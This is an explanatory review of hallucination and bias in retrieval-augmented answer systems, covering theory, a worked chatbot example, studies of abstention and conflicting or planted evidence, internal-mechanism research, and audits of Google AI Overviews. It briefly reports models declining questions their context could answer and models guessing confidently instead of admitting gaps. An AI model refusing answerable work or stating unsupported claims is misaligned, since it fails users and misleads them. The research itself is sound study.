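# Hallucination and Bias in Retrieval-Augmented Generation

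## What do hallucination and bias mean in a system that looks things up?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds documents and a language model then writes an answer with those documents in its input. Products that work this way, called *answer systems* here, include Google's AI Overviews (the written summaries above its search results) and chatbots that search the web before they reply. These systems still hallucinate and show bias. A *hallucination* is a statement presented as fact that is false or that the supplied documents do not support. *Bias* is a systematic tilt in the documents the system finds, its treatment of groups of people or the side of a dispute its answers favour.

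### Why a language model can state falsehoods fluently

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Engineers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) until it predicts about as well as it can. To write an answer, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. Whatever it can state from training alone is its *parametric knowledge*. No step in this procedure looks up a fact, and a sentence with the wrong date is as grammatical as one with the right date.

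Spelling and grammar come out right because they follow patterns that recur throughout the training text. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this contrast into a theorem. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort them by whether the model gives each one a probability above a fixed threshold. Let err_iiv (for "is it valid") be the share that this test sorts wrongly. The share of errors in the model's own output, err, then obeys

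$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |V| and |E| count the valid and the erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their actual share of the training text. Both corrections are small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and ordinary training pushes δ towards zero. So a model that cannot sort true birthdays from false ones must also write false ones, at a rate at least about twice its sorting error.

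The proof assumes error-free training text, so bad data cannot be the whole explanation. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler rule: the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, for example in an obituary, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Country capitals cause few errors because they appear so often.

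Developers then train the model further, which removes many falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the rest to scoring. Most standard tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an *abstention*, which means declining to answer because the evidence is inadequate. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so tuning a model for a higher score encourages it to guess. The people who rate answers during training add to this effect because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

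*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) recounts a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of their paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) deny that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions seem compatible, because the proof requires a right answer to every input, while the program avoids errors by answering very few questions. Retrieval can be seen as an attempt to give a language model the database without making it decline so many questions.

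### One question, step by step

Suppose a town council runs a chatbot over its own web pages, and a resident types: "What time does the pool open on Sunday?"

The system does much of its work before anyone asks a question. The council's pages and leaflets make up the *corpus*, the collection of documents that the system can search. Software cuts each document into passages, often of about a hundred words, because a long document covers too many subjects to match one question well. Cutting can cause problems, for example by separating a row of Sunday times from the heading that identifies the pool. A small model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

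The system may first rewrite the question as a search query, perhaps "swimming pool Sunday opening hours". It then turns the query into a vector too. The *retriever* scores the stored passages by how closely their vectors match the query's and returns the best ten or twenty. Many systems combine this with older keyword search, which scores passages by the words they share with the query. A second component, the *reranker*, often a language model, then compares the query with each returned passage more closely and reorders the passages. This comparison is too slow to run on the whole corpus, so a passage the retriever missed never reaches the reranker.

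Finally, the software pastes the top few passages into the input of the *generator*, the language model that writes the answer. It also includes the question and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. The pasted text is called the *context*. The generator produces its reply a word at a time, as it would without any documents. Here it writes "The pool opens at 10 on Sundays", followed by a link to the timetable. In many systems the generator also writes the citation, which can be wrong like any other part of the reply.

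*A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) identifies three core components of the method: retrieval, generation and the integration of external knowledge with the model's own. The third is easy to overlook because no separate piece of software performs it. The model still has its parametric knowledge, which it learned in training, after the documents are retrieved. If that knowledge differs from the council's pages about the pool, the result is a *knowledge conflict*. The generator's answer follows one or the other, usually with no indication to the resident that they differed.

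### The 2020 design and its promises

The name and the basic design come from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, a team from Facebook AI Research, University College London and New York University. Their corpus was Wikipedia as it stood in December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. For a question x, the retriever gave each passage z a probability

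$$p(z|x) \;\propto\; \exp\big(d(z)^{\top} q(x)\big)$$

where d(z) and q(x) are the vectors of the passage and the question. The product in the bracket is large when the two vectors point the same way. In the simpler of the paper's two versions, the generator then worked out how likely an answer y was given each of the top passages, and the system added these up, weighted by the retriever's probabilities:

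$$p(y|x) \;\approx\; \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top } k} p(z|x)\; p(y|x,z)$$

Later systems mostly drop the weighted sum and paste all the top passages into one input. The formula is still useful because it shows that anything that raises a passage's retrieval score, whether relevance, style or luck, also raises that passage's influence on the answer.

Lewis and colleagues described three problems with models that rely on parametric knowledge alone: their knowledge is hard to revise, their predictions give little insight into where they come from, and they may hallucinate. Retrieval could help with each. An operator could update the system by replacing the stored documents, without retraining the model. Answers would be based on actual text, which should make hallucination less likely. And because the documents are ordinary prose, a person could read them, check answers against them and correct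 them.

These promises depend on someone keeping the corpus current and on readers opening the source, neither of which the model controls. The paper itself warns that Wikipedia or any other source "will probably never be entirely factual and completely devoid of bias". It also lists as an advantage that the generator can fall back on parametric knowledge when the retrieved passages lack the answer, and may still get it right. That fallback now looks like a risk too, because it also allows claims that no document supports. Kalai and colleagues observe that adding a search step does not change the incentive to guess, since right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search does not produce a confident answer.

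### False claims and unsupported claims

An *unsupported claim* is one that the supplied or cited documents do not back, whether or not it is true. The pool example shows the difference between truth and support. Suppose the pool opens at 10 on Sundays, as listed in the current timetable, and has a café. An old leaflet listing the opening time as 9 is still on the council's site.

| | The retrieved text supports the claim | The retrieved text does not support it |
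|---|---|---|
| **True** | "It opens at 10", from the timetable | "It has a café", which no retrieved page mentions |
| **False** | "It opens at 9", from the old leaflet | "It opens at 7", a time found on no page |

The answer taken from the leaflet deserves the most attention. The retriever found a page on the right subject, the generator reproduced it correctly, and the citation is correct. The answer is faithful to the leaflet, yet the resident finds the door locked. Anyone who checked the answer only against the cited page would miss the error.

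The café example has real counterparts. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) reproduces a case in which a system was given passages on sesame milk and wrote that the milk is made by grinding the seeds to a powder and mixing them with water. The answer is labeled a "hallucination". According to the accompanying note, it might be correct, but the passages do not directly give the method.

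Researchers disagree about which cells of the table count as hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language post on the research by Kalai and colleagues, uses the term only for plausible but false statements, which is the bottom row. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, used it for any part of a summary that the source document does not support, which is the right-hand column. They called unsupported additions that happen to be true "factual hallucination", for example when a summary correctly gives the year of a London mayoral election as 2016 but the article never mentions the year. They considered such additions acceptable if they improved the summary.

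In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define hallucination by whether the input supports an answer, rather than whether the answer is true. They imagine a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town and a user who asks where, according to the document, the games took place. "Paris" is true, but they class it as a hallucination. By the same reasoning, "Cape Town" would be false but not a hallucination. They argue that judging truth requires an outside authority, which can be hard to find or disputed, whereas anyone with the input can check an answer against it. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keep both ideas and refer to "factuality" and "faithfulness" hallucination.

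The wide definition (false or unsupported) covers every cell except the top left. It suits a reader who wants to know whether to rely on an answer, but it groups together problems that need different fixes. A better corpus would fix the leaflet problem but not the invented 7 o'clock. A generator that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would never produce the 7 o'clock, but it would still repeat the leaflet and would leave out the café. A published hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which cells it counts.

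### Kinds of bias

An answer can consist entirely of true, supported claims and still be biased, because the system has chosen which true things to include.

*Social bias* is a systematic tilt in answers for or against groups of people, for example by gender, race, age or religion. It can come from the language model, which picks up such tilts from its training data, as *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems* (2026) notes of systems that recommend products or films. It can also be in the search results before a model writes an answer. *Towards Fair Rankings* (2025) describes one way to detect it there, in which a language model labels each passage in a ranking as neutral, tilted towards men or tilted towards women, and the labels are used to measure how fair the ranking is.

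*Political slant* means favouring one party, ideology or side of a public dispute. If someone asks the council's chatbot whether closing the pool on Mondays was a good decision, the answer may well lean towards yes, because the corpus holds the council's press releases and none of the protesters' letters. Slant is harder to test for than social bias. A tester can check for social bias by changing the gender of a person in a question and comparing the two answers, but a policy dispute seldom has an agreed neutral answer to compare against.

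*Source bias* is a retriever's tendency to rank model-written text above human-written text of similar meaning. The term does not refer to preferring one newspaper to another. *Large Language Models for Information Retrieval* (2023) extends it to rerankers and mentions one suspected cause, the lower *perplexity* of model-written text, which means that the text is more predictable to a language model.

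The remaining kind of bias is a preference for a position in the list. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) separates two meanings of "position bias". In the older one, people click on whatever is at the top, which skews the records a system later learns from. In the newer one, the order of the candidates changes the language model's output. The same effect in RAG would mean that reordering ten passages could change the answer.

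Source bias and a preference for position can each favor particular people or political views, even though neither is about people or politics. If one side of a dispute published far more machine-written text than the other, a retriever with source bias would rank that side's text higher without having any political preference. For recommenders, *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) concludes that fairness has to be examined across the whole pipeline, not only in the final ranking. Answer systems also have to be examined across the whole pipeline, for both hallucination and bias.

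### Where error and bias can enter

- The corpus may hold documents that are wrong, out of date, one-sided or planted, or it may simply lack the one that matters.
- Query writing can build in an assumption. "Why is the pool shut on Sundays?" will tend to fetch pages about closures, and a system that rewrites the question may keep the false premise or add one.
- Retrieval can rank the right passage too low. A chatty leaflet may match the wording of a question better than a timetable made up of figures does.
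- Reranking hands the choice to a second model, with preferences of its own, and can push the best passage below the cut.
- Answer writing can misread a passage, blend two that disagree or fill a gap from parametric knowledge. It can fail even with *sufficient context*, meaning context that contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer.
- Reuse turns an answer into a document. A resident posts the chatbot's "7 o'clock" on a community page, the system later collects that page into its corpus, and the invented time now has a source to cite.

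## Why do models still make things up when they have documents in front of them?

When a RAG system gives a wrong answer, either the retrieved passages lacked the answer, or they contained it and the generator misused them. A better retriever can help only with the first problem, so it matters how often each one happens. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to tell the two apart.

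### Missing answers and misused answers

They define context C as sufficient for a question Q if and only if some answer A′ is plausible for Q given the information in C. "Plausible" means of the right kind, so a question about a birthplace needs a place. The pool's timetable is sufficient context for the resident who asked about Sunday opening, but a page about swimming lessons is not, even though it is on the same subject. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is also insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but adding a sentence about Ali's train ride from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

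The definition of sufficient context doesn't require the context to be true, so the council's old leaflet, which gives a 9 o'clock opening, also counts as sufficient. Joren and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a working system has no correct answers to compare against and must judge from the question and the passages alone. As a result, a check for sufficiency will never detect a false document.

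The researchers needed an automatic rater to sort questions in bulk by whether the context was sufficient to answer them. They labelled 115 difficult question-context pairs by hand and tested several models on them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched the labels 93% of the time. They then used it to rate three sets of test questions: 452 from FreshQA, which asks about changing facts and comes with hand-picked web pages; 500 from MuSiQue, where each answer combines two to four facts; and 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions draw on Wikipedia. In MuSiQue, 55.4% of the instances lacked sufficient context, even though the dataset supplies its own passages and the questions came from its "answerable" part. Some of the errors counted against models in such tests are therefore caused by missing information.

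With sufficient context, the models gave more correct answers, but when they failed they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Without sufficient context, both wrong answers and abstentions became more common, though the leading models of the time still answered correctly in 35–62% of cases. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to parametric knowledge. Luck also helps with yes-or-no questions, and the rater sometimes errs. In other cases the passages supply part of the answer and the model fills in the rest, so the gap-filling that produces hallucinations also produces many correct answers. For example, one context described *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* as a video game and named Walt Disney as a voice of Mickey Mouse, and the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series.

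An example with 100 questions illustrates how far better search can solve the problem. **All the rates are invented.** Suppose that with sufficient context, the generator is right 80% of the time, declines 10% and is wrong 10%. Without sufficient context, it is right 40% of the time, declines 20% and is wrong 40%.

| Questions with sufficient context | Right | Declined | Wrong despite sufficient context | Wrong without it | Total wrong |
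|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 68 | 13 | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| 90 | 76 | 11 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| 100 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If s is the share of questions with sufficient context, and e₁ and e₀ are the error rates with and without it, the number of wrong answers is

$$100\,\big[\,s\,e_1 + (1-s)\,e_0\,\big]$$

As s approaches 1, this falls to 100e₁, which is ten here. Even a perfect retriever leaves those ten errors, and only a change to the generator (or to the documents, if they are false) can remove them. Making the system decline whenever the context is insufficient would prevent 12 wrong answers in the top row but also lose 12 right ones. This is why Joren and colleagues combined sufficiency with the model's own confidence in their method for choosing which questions to answer.

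### Do documents make a model less willing to decline?

In the same study, models declined to answer less often when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o changed little, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may make a model more confident, but they did not test this.

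Abstaining less often is not necessarily a fault. Gemini declined every question when it had no documents, so it could not have answered any correctly. Answering more questions does harm only when the extra answers are wrong, and measuring that cleanly requires questions that neither the documents nor the model's training can answer.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, wrote 300 questions about features of the video game Minecraft that appeared on the game's wiki after 31 March 2025, and gave models a copy of the wiki from that date to search. They also checked for models that might have seen the newer pages in training. One question asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the stored pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B denied that copper horse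 armor exists and gave its protection as 0. Llama 3.3 70B, working without retrieval, invented a value of 8. Thakur and colleagues count only Gemma's reply as a correct abstention, because a model whose sources stop in March 2025 cannot rule out that something was added later.

Across 27 models, some tested with and without a step-by-step "thinking" mode, retrieval raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17.1% without documents to 56.4% after one search. This does not contradict the earlier result, because Joren and colleagues counted abstentions over all questions and Thakur and colleagues counted them only over unanswerable ones. But the earlier figures do not prove that documents make models reckless. Relevant passages can expose a gap, as the list of four armor types did for Gemma.

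Letting models ask for up to two further rounds of retrieval undid part of the gain. Correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on 700 answerable questions hardly changed (68.5% to 69.3%). Adding both query rewriting and reranking lowered correct abstention in all 12 models that Thakur and colleagues tested that way. One case suggests how this can happen. GPT-OSS 120B declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after further retrieval it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. The experiment cannot show whether the extra text or the extra prompting caused the general decline, because it added both at once.

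Models also got many of the answerable questions wrong after a successful search. The retriever included the target passage in its five results in 91% of cases, yet average accuracy after one search was 68.5%. Even if every failed search led to a wrong answer, the models still answered more than 20% of the questions incorrectly with the right passage in the context. Larger models did better on these questions, but neither size nor release date was significantly related to correct abstention. These results come from a single game's wiki, and the prompt never warned the models that the game might have changed since.

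### Misleading and partly sufficient evidence

A model that reliably declines to answer when its documents lack the answer may still repeat a false answer when they contain one. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested the same questions with different sets of passages. The missing-evidence condition used five passages on the subject that did not contain the answer. The misleading condition used four passages without the answer and one genuine passage in which he had replaced the answer with a wrong one of the same type. For example, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn now named Anne Archer. The model should decline to answer in both conditions.

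The three models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, were explicitly instructed to abstain if the context was inadequate. They answered at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% on average when the false passage was present, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B answered 74.3% of the misleading questions drawn from real Google searches. Asking the models to reason first about whether the context was sufficient lowered the average only to 37.8%.

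This is to be expected from the definition of sufficient context. The altered passage contains a plausible answer, so a model that checks only for sufficiency should answer. The models also had little reason to doubt the passage, because they could answer only 12% of these questions correctly without documents and none of the other passages contradicted the false one. Setiawan's result is therefore little evidence about larger models with better parametric knowledge, or about cases where a second source disagrees. It does apply to a small model running over a company's private files, where nothing in its training would reveal an error.

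Retrieved documents often answer only part of a question. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) ran a pilot on three-part questions, such as whether a visa applicant must pay the UK health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free and whether the family is covered. The supplied material answered some parts but not others, and often contained related details that could lead a model to infer an unsupported answer. Mohammadi scored each part separately because a single score for the whole reply would hide a mix of good and bad answers.

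When told only that the text was reference material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts the text did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that instructed them to answer only from the text and admit any gaps lowered these rates to 0% and 6%. So the models were able to avoid unsupported claims, and the high rates came largely from an unclear instruction.

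The remaining errors were harder to spot because the models overstated what the material said. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" in an English test became a flat requirement of 6.5. People would find this hard to notice even with the source open, since the number is correct and only the word "most" is missing. These errors are also hard to measure. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, 2% of the covered parts in Haiku's own answers and 8% in Llama's contained an added claim. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures for the same answers were 17% and 19%. Mohammadi's blind labels matched the two judges on 20 and 22 of 30 parts. The pilot had only 30 cases, all written by one person, so it is better evidence that this kind of error exists than of how common it is.

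*LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a broader test of generators, reports similar results. Most models correctly declined to answer when a passage was incomplete, but they often hallucinated when an ambiguous question looked answerable from general knowledge. Some also declined when they had enough information. Qwen3-235B, a large model, did so 12% of the time, and smaller models tended to be worse. An error rate that ignores these needless refusals would overstate how useful the smaller models are.

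### When the sources disagree

Researchers disagree about whether a model will follow retrieved text or its parametric knowledge when the two conflict. *Accommodate Knowledge Conflicts in Retrieval-augmented LLMs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists studies in which models favour the context and others in which they keep to what they learned. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers write the conflicting text. Setiawan recounts that Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in passages and found that models tended to ignore the change, while Xie and colleagues (2024) attributed this result to crude swaps. When the contrary evidence was coherent and convincing, the models readily followed it.

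Wang and colleagues propose that the outcome depends on the balance between the two sources. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the answer. If P(a) is the probability that the model gives to an answer a once it has the question and the retrieved text, the entropy is

$$H = \sum_{a} P(a)\,\log\frac{1}{P(a)}$$

averaged over all questions and texts. It is zero when the text and question leave only one possible answer, and it grows as probability spreads over several. On their account, a model settles firmly on one source when the retrieved text differs greatly in how much it contradicts the model's knowledge and how much it adds. Near the boundary between the two preferences, uncertainty peaks and the answer becomes unreliable. The derivation uses several approximations, and the experiments used two models of 7 billion parameters, so the idea is a reasonable way to reconcile the earlier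 studies but not yet an established law.

Strong associations from training can override a prompt even without retrieval. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to get there. In a larger test, models had to choose between two similar scientists using a description that included one fact ruling out the wrong candidate. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. Models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant fact separately.

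Hu and colleagues explain this by proving that if the misleading association is frequent enough in the training data, the model will give it more weight than the correct one. But the proof assumes that the prompt does not shift the odds between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the result. The experiments are better evidence, though they bear on RAG only indirectly, because a retrieved passage may be a stronger cue than one clause in a description.

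Retrieved documents can also contradict one another. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled ContextConflict, a set of 5,781 such cases, and tested seven models on it. Three of its six categories have one right answer. Temporal conflicts involve claims that were true at different times, misinformation conflicts include false evidence, and inferential conflicts appear only when the reader reasons across several passages. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models.

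| Type of conflict | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 68.0% | 61.9% | 65.7% | 19.5% |
| Misinformation | 61.5% | 54.6% | 38.6% | 27.5% |
| Inferential | 43.6% | 44.3% | 42.4% | 24.8% |

Leading models in 2025 got at least three in ten of these questions wrong even when they were given all the evidence. Stronger models have appeared since, and GPT-5 wrote some of the false evidence, which may have affected its score.

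In the other three categories, the passages give opposing perspectives, describe different people with the same name, or make compatible claims at different levels of detail, and a good answer should cover every passage. For these categories, Yang and colleagues used a method called Shapley attribution to measure how much each passage contributed to the answer. They had a small separate model calculate how probable the answer was with and without a passage, then averaged the difference over all combinations of the other passages. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first passage accounted for 69.0% of the total contribution in the shared-name cases, which had about three passages on average, so an even split would have given it roughly a third. It accounted for 38.4% in the cases about detail and 35.0% in those about perspective, where an even split would have given it about a fifth.

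All seven models favoured earlier evidence, even when the passages were shuffled. The contribution scores agreed only moderately with human raters, about as well as the raters agreed with each other. In an answer system, the retriever's ranking therefore influences the answer through both the selection of passages and their order. A check for unsupported claims will not reveal this. On the perspective questions, the passages supported 92.5% of the claims by GPT-OSS 20B, yet its answers drew on those passages unevenly.

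### What happens inside the model

Several groups have looked for the source of these errors in the model's internal calculations. A typical language model processes text in a stack of layers. It keeps a vector, called the *residual stream*, for each word or part of a word, and every layer adds to it. *Attention heads* add information from earlier words, including those in the retrieved passages. *Feed-forward networks* (FFNs) then transform the vector, and earlier research suggests they store much of the model's parametric knowledge.

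Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, defined one score for each of these contributions:

$$\mathcal{E} = \cos(e,\,x_n), \qquad \mathcal{P} = \mathrm{JSD}\big(q(x^{\text{before}})\,\|\,q(x^{\text{after}})\big)$$

For the context score 𝓔, the final vectors of the 10% of context words to which a head attended most are averaged to get e. The score is high if e points in a similar direction to xₙ, the vector of the word being written. The parametric score 𝓟 measures how much an FFN changed the prediction. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the next-word probabilities, written q, calculated from the vector before and after the FFN.

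The scores were applied to Llama 2 7B answers that people had already marked as truthful or hallucinated. In the hallucinated answers, the context score was lower on average for 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and FFNs in the later layers had higher parametric scores. The heads most closely tied to hallucination were often *copying heads*, which carry information from one word to another. More often than not, these heads had attended to the right text, and the model lost the information later, while writing.

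Because these correlations do not establish causation, Sun and colleagues also intervened on the model. Adding noise to the copying heads and amplifying the later FFNs lowered the probability that the model assigned to truthful answers more than doing the same to other components did. This shows that these parts matter for reproducing a truthful answer, but not that they produce hallucinations in ordinary use. The opposite intervention is more relevant to that question. When the scores signalled a likely hallucination, strengthening the copying heads and weakening the FFNs made answers somewhat more truthful, as judged by GPT-4o.

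The two scores can also serve as a detector:

$$\mathcal{H} = \alpha \sum \mathcal{P} - \beta \sum \mathcal{E}$$

The sums run over the selected FFNs and heads, and α and β are positive weights fitted to data. A higher 𝓗 means a more suspect answer. Given one hallucinated and one truthful answer from Llama 2 7B, the better version of the detector gave the hallucinated one a higher score about 75% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the best rival method reached 73%. On a second dataset the lead was larger, 79% to 71%.

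Later work supports parts of this explanation. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) also finds that later layers emphasize parametric knowledge more, which limits the influence of the retrieved text. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* traced each fragment of an answer back to the text it depended on and found that hallucinated fragments relied more on what the model had just written and less on the supplied context. This would help explain how an answer can start from the document and drift away from it.

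Other successors question whether the scores measure what their names suggest. *LUMINA* (2025) objects that researchers must choose the heads and layers afresh for each model and dataset, and that nobody had verified that the scores reflect the use of context or stored knowledge. 𝓟 also depends on converting internal vectors into word probabilities, which *FACTUM* (2026) considers unreliable. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that a method that looks for signs of truthfulness in the model's internal state, without separating context from parametric knowledge, does about as well as ReDeEP on one of its main datasets. Success at detection is therefore weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. *InterpDetect* (2025), which builds on ReDeEP, notes that models can also make the opposite error, relying too heavily on retrieved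 text when their own knowledge would have complemented it.

In their study of conflicting documents, Yang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B. For most types of conflict, classifiers using the middle and later layers could distinguish conflicting from consistent evidence well. They conclude that the model represents the conflict internally even when its answer doesn't reflect it. However, they made the consistent versions mostly by removing passages, so the classifiers may have been detecting the smaller amount of evidence rather than the absence of conflict.

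Their evidence on the preference for early passages is stronger, because they changed the model's internal state and observed the result. They gave the model each passage alone and averaged the resulting vectors. Compared with this average, the vector for all the passages together was skewed towards the first passage. Shifting that vector back towards the average while the model wrote raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on temporal conflicts from 19.5% to 38.7%. The same correction raised the stronger GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on temporal conflicts only from 63.2% to 64.1%, but raised its accuracy on inferential conflicts by ten points.

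## How often do deployed answer systems get things wrong?

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the passages themselves, so they could tell a failed search from a misread page. An auditor of a commercial answer system sees only the question, the answer and its links. They have to check the answer against the cited pages or ask experts to judge it, and usually cannot tell which component caused a mistake.

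### Google's AI Overviews, claim by claim

Google has said that its AI Overviews generally do not hallucinate the way other language-model products might. To test this, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected the searches trending in the United States each day from 13 March to 21 April 2026. Their software entered 55,393 searches into Google, using a new browser with no history for each one. An overview appeared for 7,583 of them, or 13.7%. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest.

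An overview typically contains about a dozen claims, some of which may be right and others wrong. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, therefore split each overview into individual claims. For example, it split a short text about the 2026 NFL draft into 13 claims, including that the draft would take place in Pittsburgh and that ABC would broadcast it. The model replaced pronouns with names so that each claim made sense alone. It was also instructed to leave out opinions and advice.

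The same model then compared each claim with the text of the pages that the overview cited and chose one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states it directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
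| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the pages describe a single loop around it) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on the site AXS | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count the last three labels as unsupported, and these labels cover 10,816 of the 98,020 claims (11.0%). Omission was the main failure, about 2.6 times as common as contradiction. Unsupported claims clustered in certain overviews. The cited pages backed every claim in 41.9% of the overviews, but fewer than half of the claims in 2.7%.

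Two people checked samples of the model's work. Among 1,379 extracted claims they found 24 faulty ones, but the model had also missed 273 facts. In the football example, it left out ESPN, the first broadcaster on the list. The 11.0% therefore covers only the facts that the model extracted. The checkers then reviewed 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. In the other two cases the model's verdict was too favorable, and one of those verdicts was "Clear". Because "Clear" covers so many claims, the overall rate would rise by about four percentage points if 5% of them were really unsupported.

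Other features of the method probably made the rate too high. The software did not read pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, and about 60% of the claims labelled "Incorrect" or "Omitted" came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If the unread pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Some pages had also changed by the time the software read them. In the climate category, the cited pages appeared to support only 48.2% of claims, mainly because many overviews gave live weather readings and the forecast pages had since changed.

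The result also applies only to trending searches, about half of which concerned sport. Health had one of the best scores, with 94.8% of claims supported, but that score is based on only 74 overviews.

The audit measured source quality with a credibility score for websites, which runs from 0 to 1 and is based on ratings by experts and the public. Reuters scores 1 and Facebook 0.407. The sites that overviews cited averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the ordinary results on the same page. But Xu and colleagues found that source quality and support for claims were largely independent. A system can cite a reputable page and still add something that the page does not contain, so sending it to better websites would not be enough to prevent unsupported claims.

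### Medical answers

A later audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), found much weaker support for health answers. Between 16 and 18 September 2026, it sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations. AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. HallOumi, a small model built to compare statements with source documents, could check 12,175 statements against the pages they cited, and classified 47.1% as supported.

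When the researchers checked 100 statements by hand, they disagreed with HallOumi on 19, and in 16 of those they found support that it had missed. Correcting for this raises the estimate to 56.7%, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. A further 20.8% of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation.

In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped its head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave. Xu and colleagues had told their model to leave out advice, so it would probably never have checked this sentence. This helps to explain why their earlier audit found so much better support for health claims. Agnoli and colleagues also point out that their own questions were more complex than trending searches and that they used a different model to check the answers.

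Unsupported statements can still be true, so the researchers also tested whether the overviews were medically sound. GPT-4.1 graded them against criteria that physicians had written for each HealthBench question. On average, the overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Missing content, rather than errors, accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points. However, for 2,065 of the questions, the physicians had also listed specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one of them. One such claim was that blood levels should be checked every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

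Support and accuracy were unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Overviews without citations scored about as well for accuracy and completeness as those with citations (40.4% and 39.2% of the points). Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may answer mainly from its parametric knowledge, or may write the answer first and then look for matching links. The web pages may also be out of date or differ from what the physicians wanted. The results don't show which of these explanations apply, because the study did not test the same model without retrieval.

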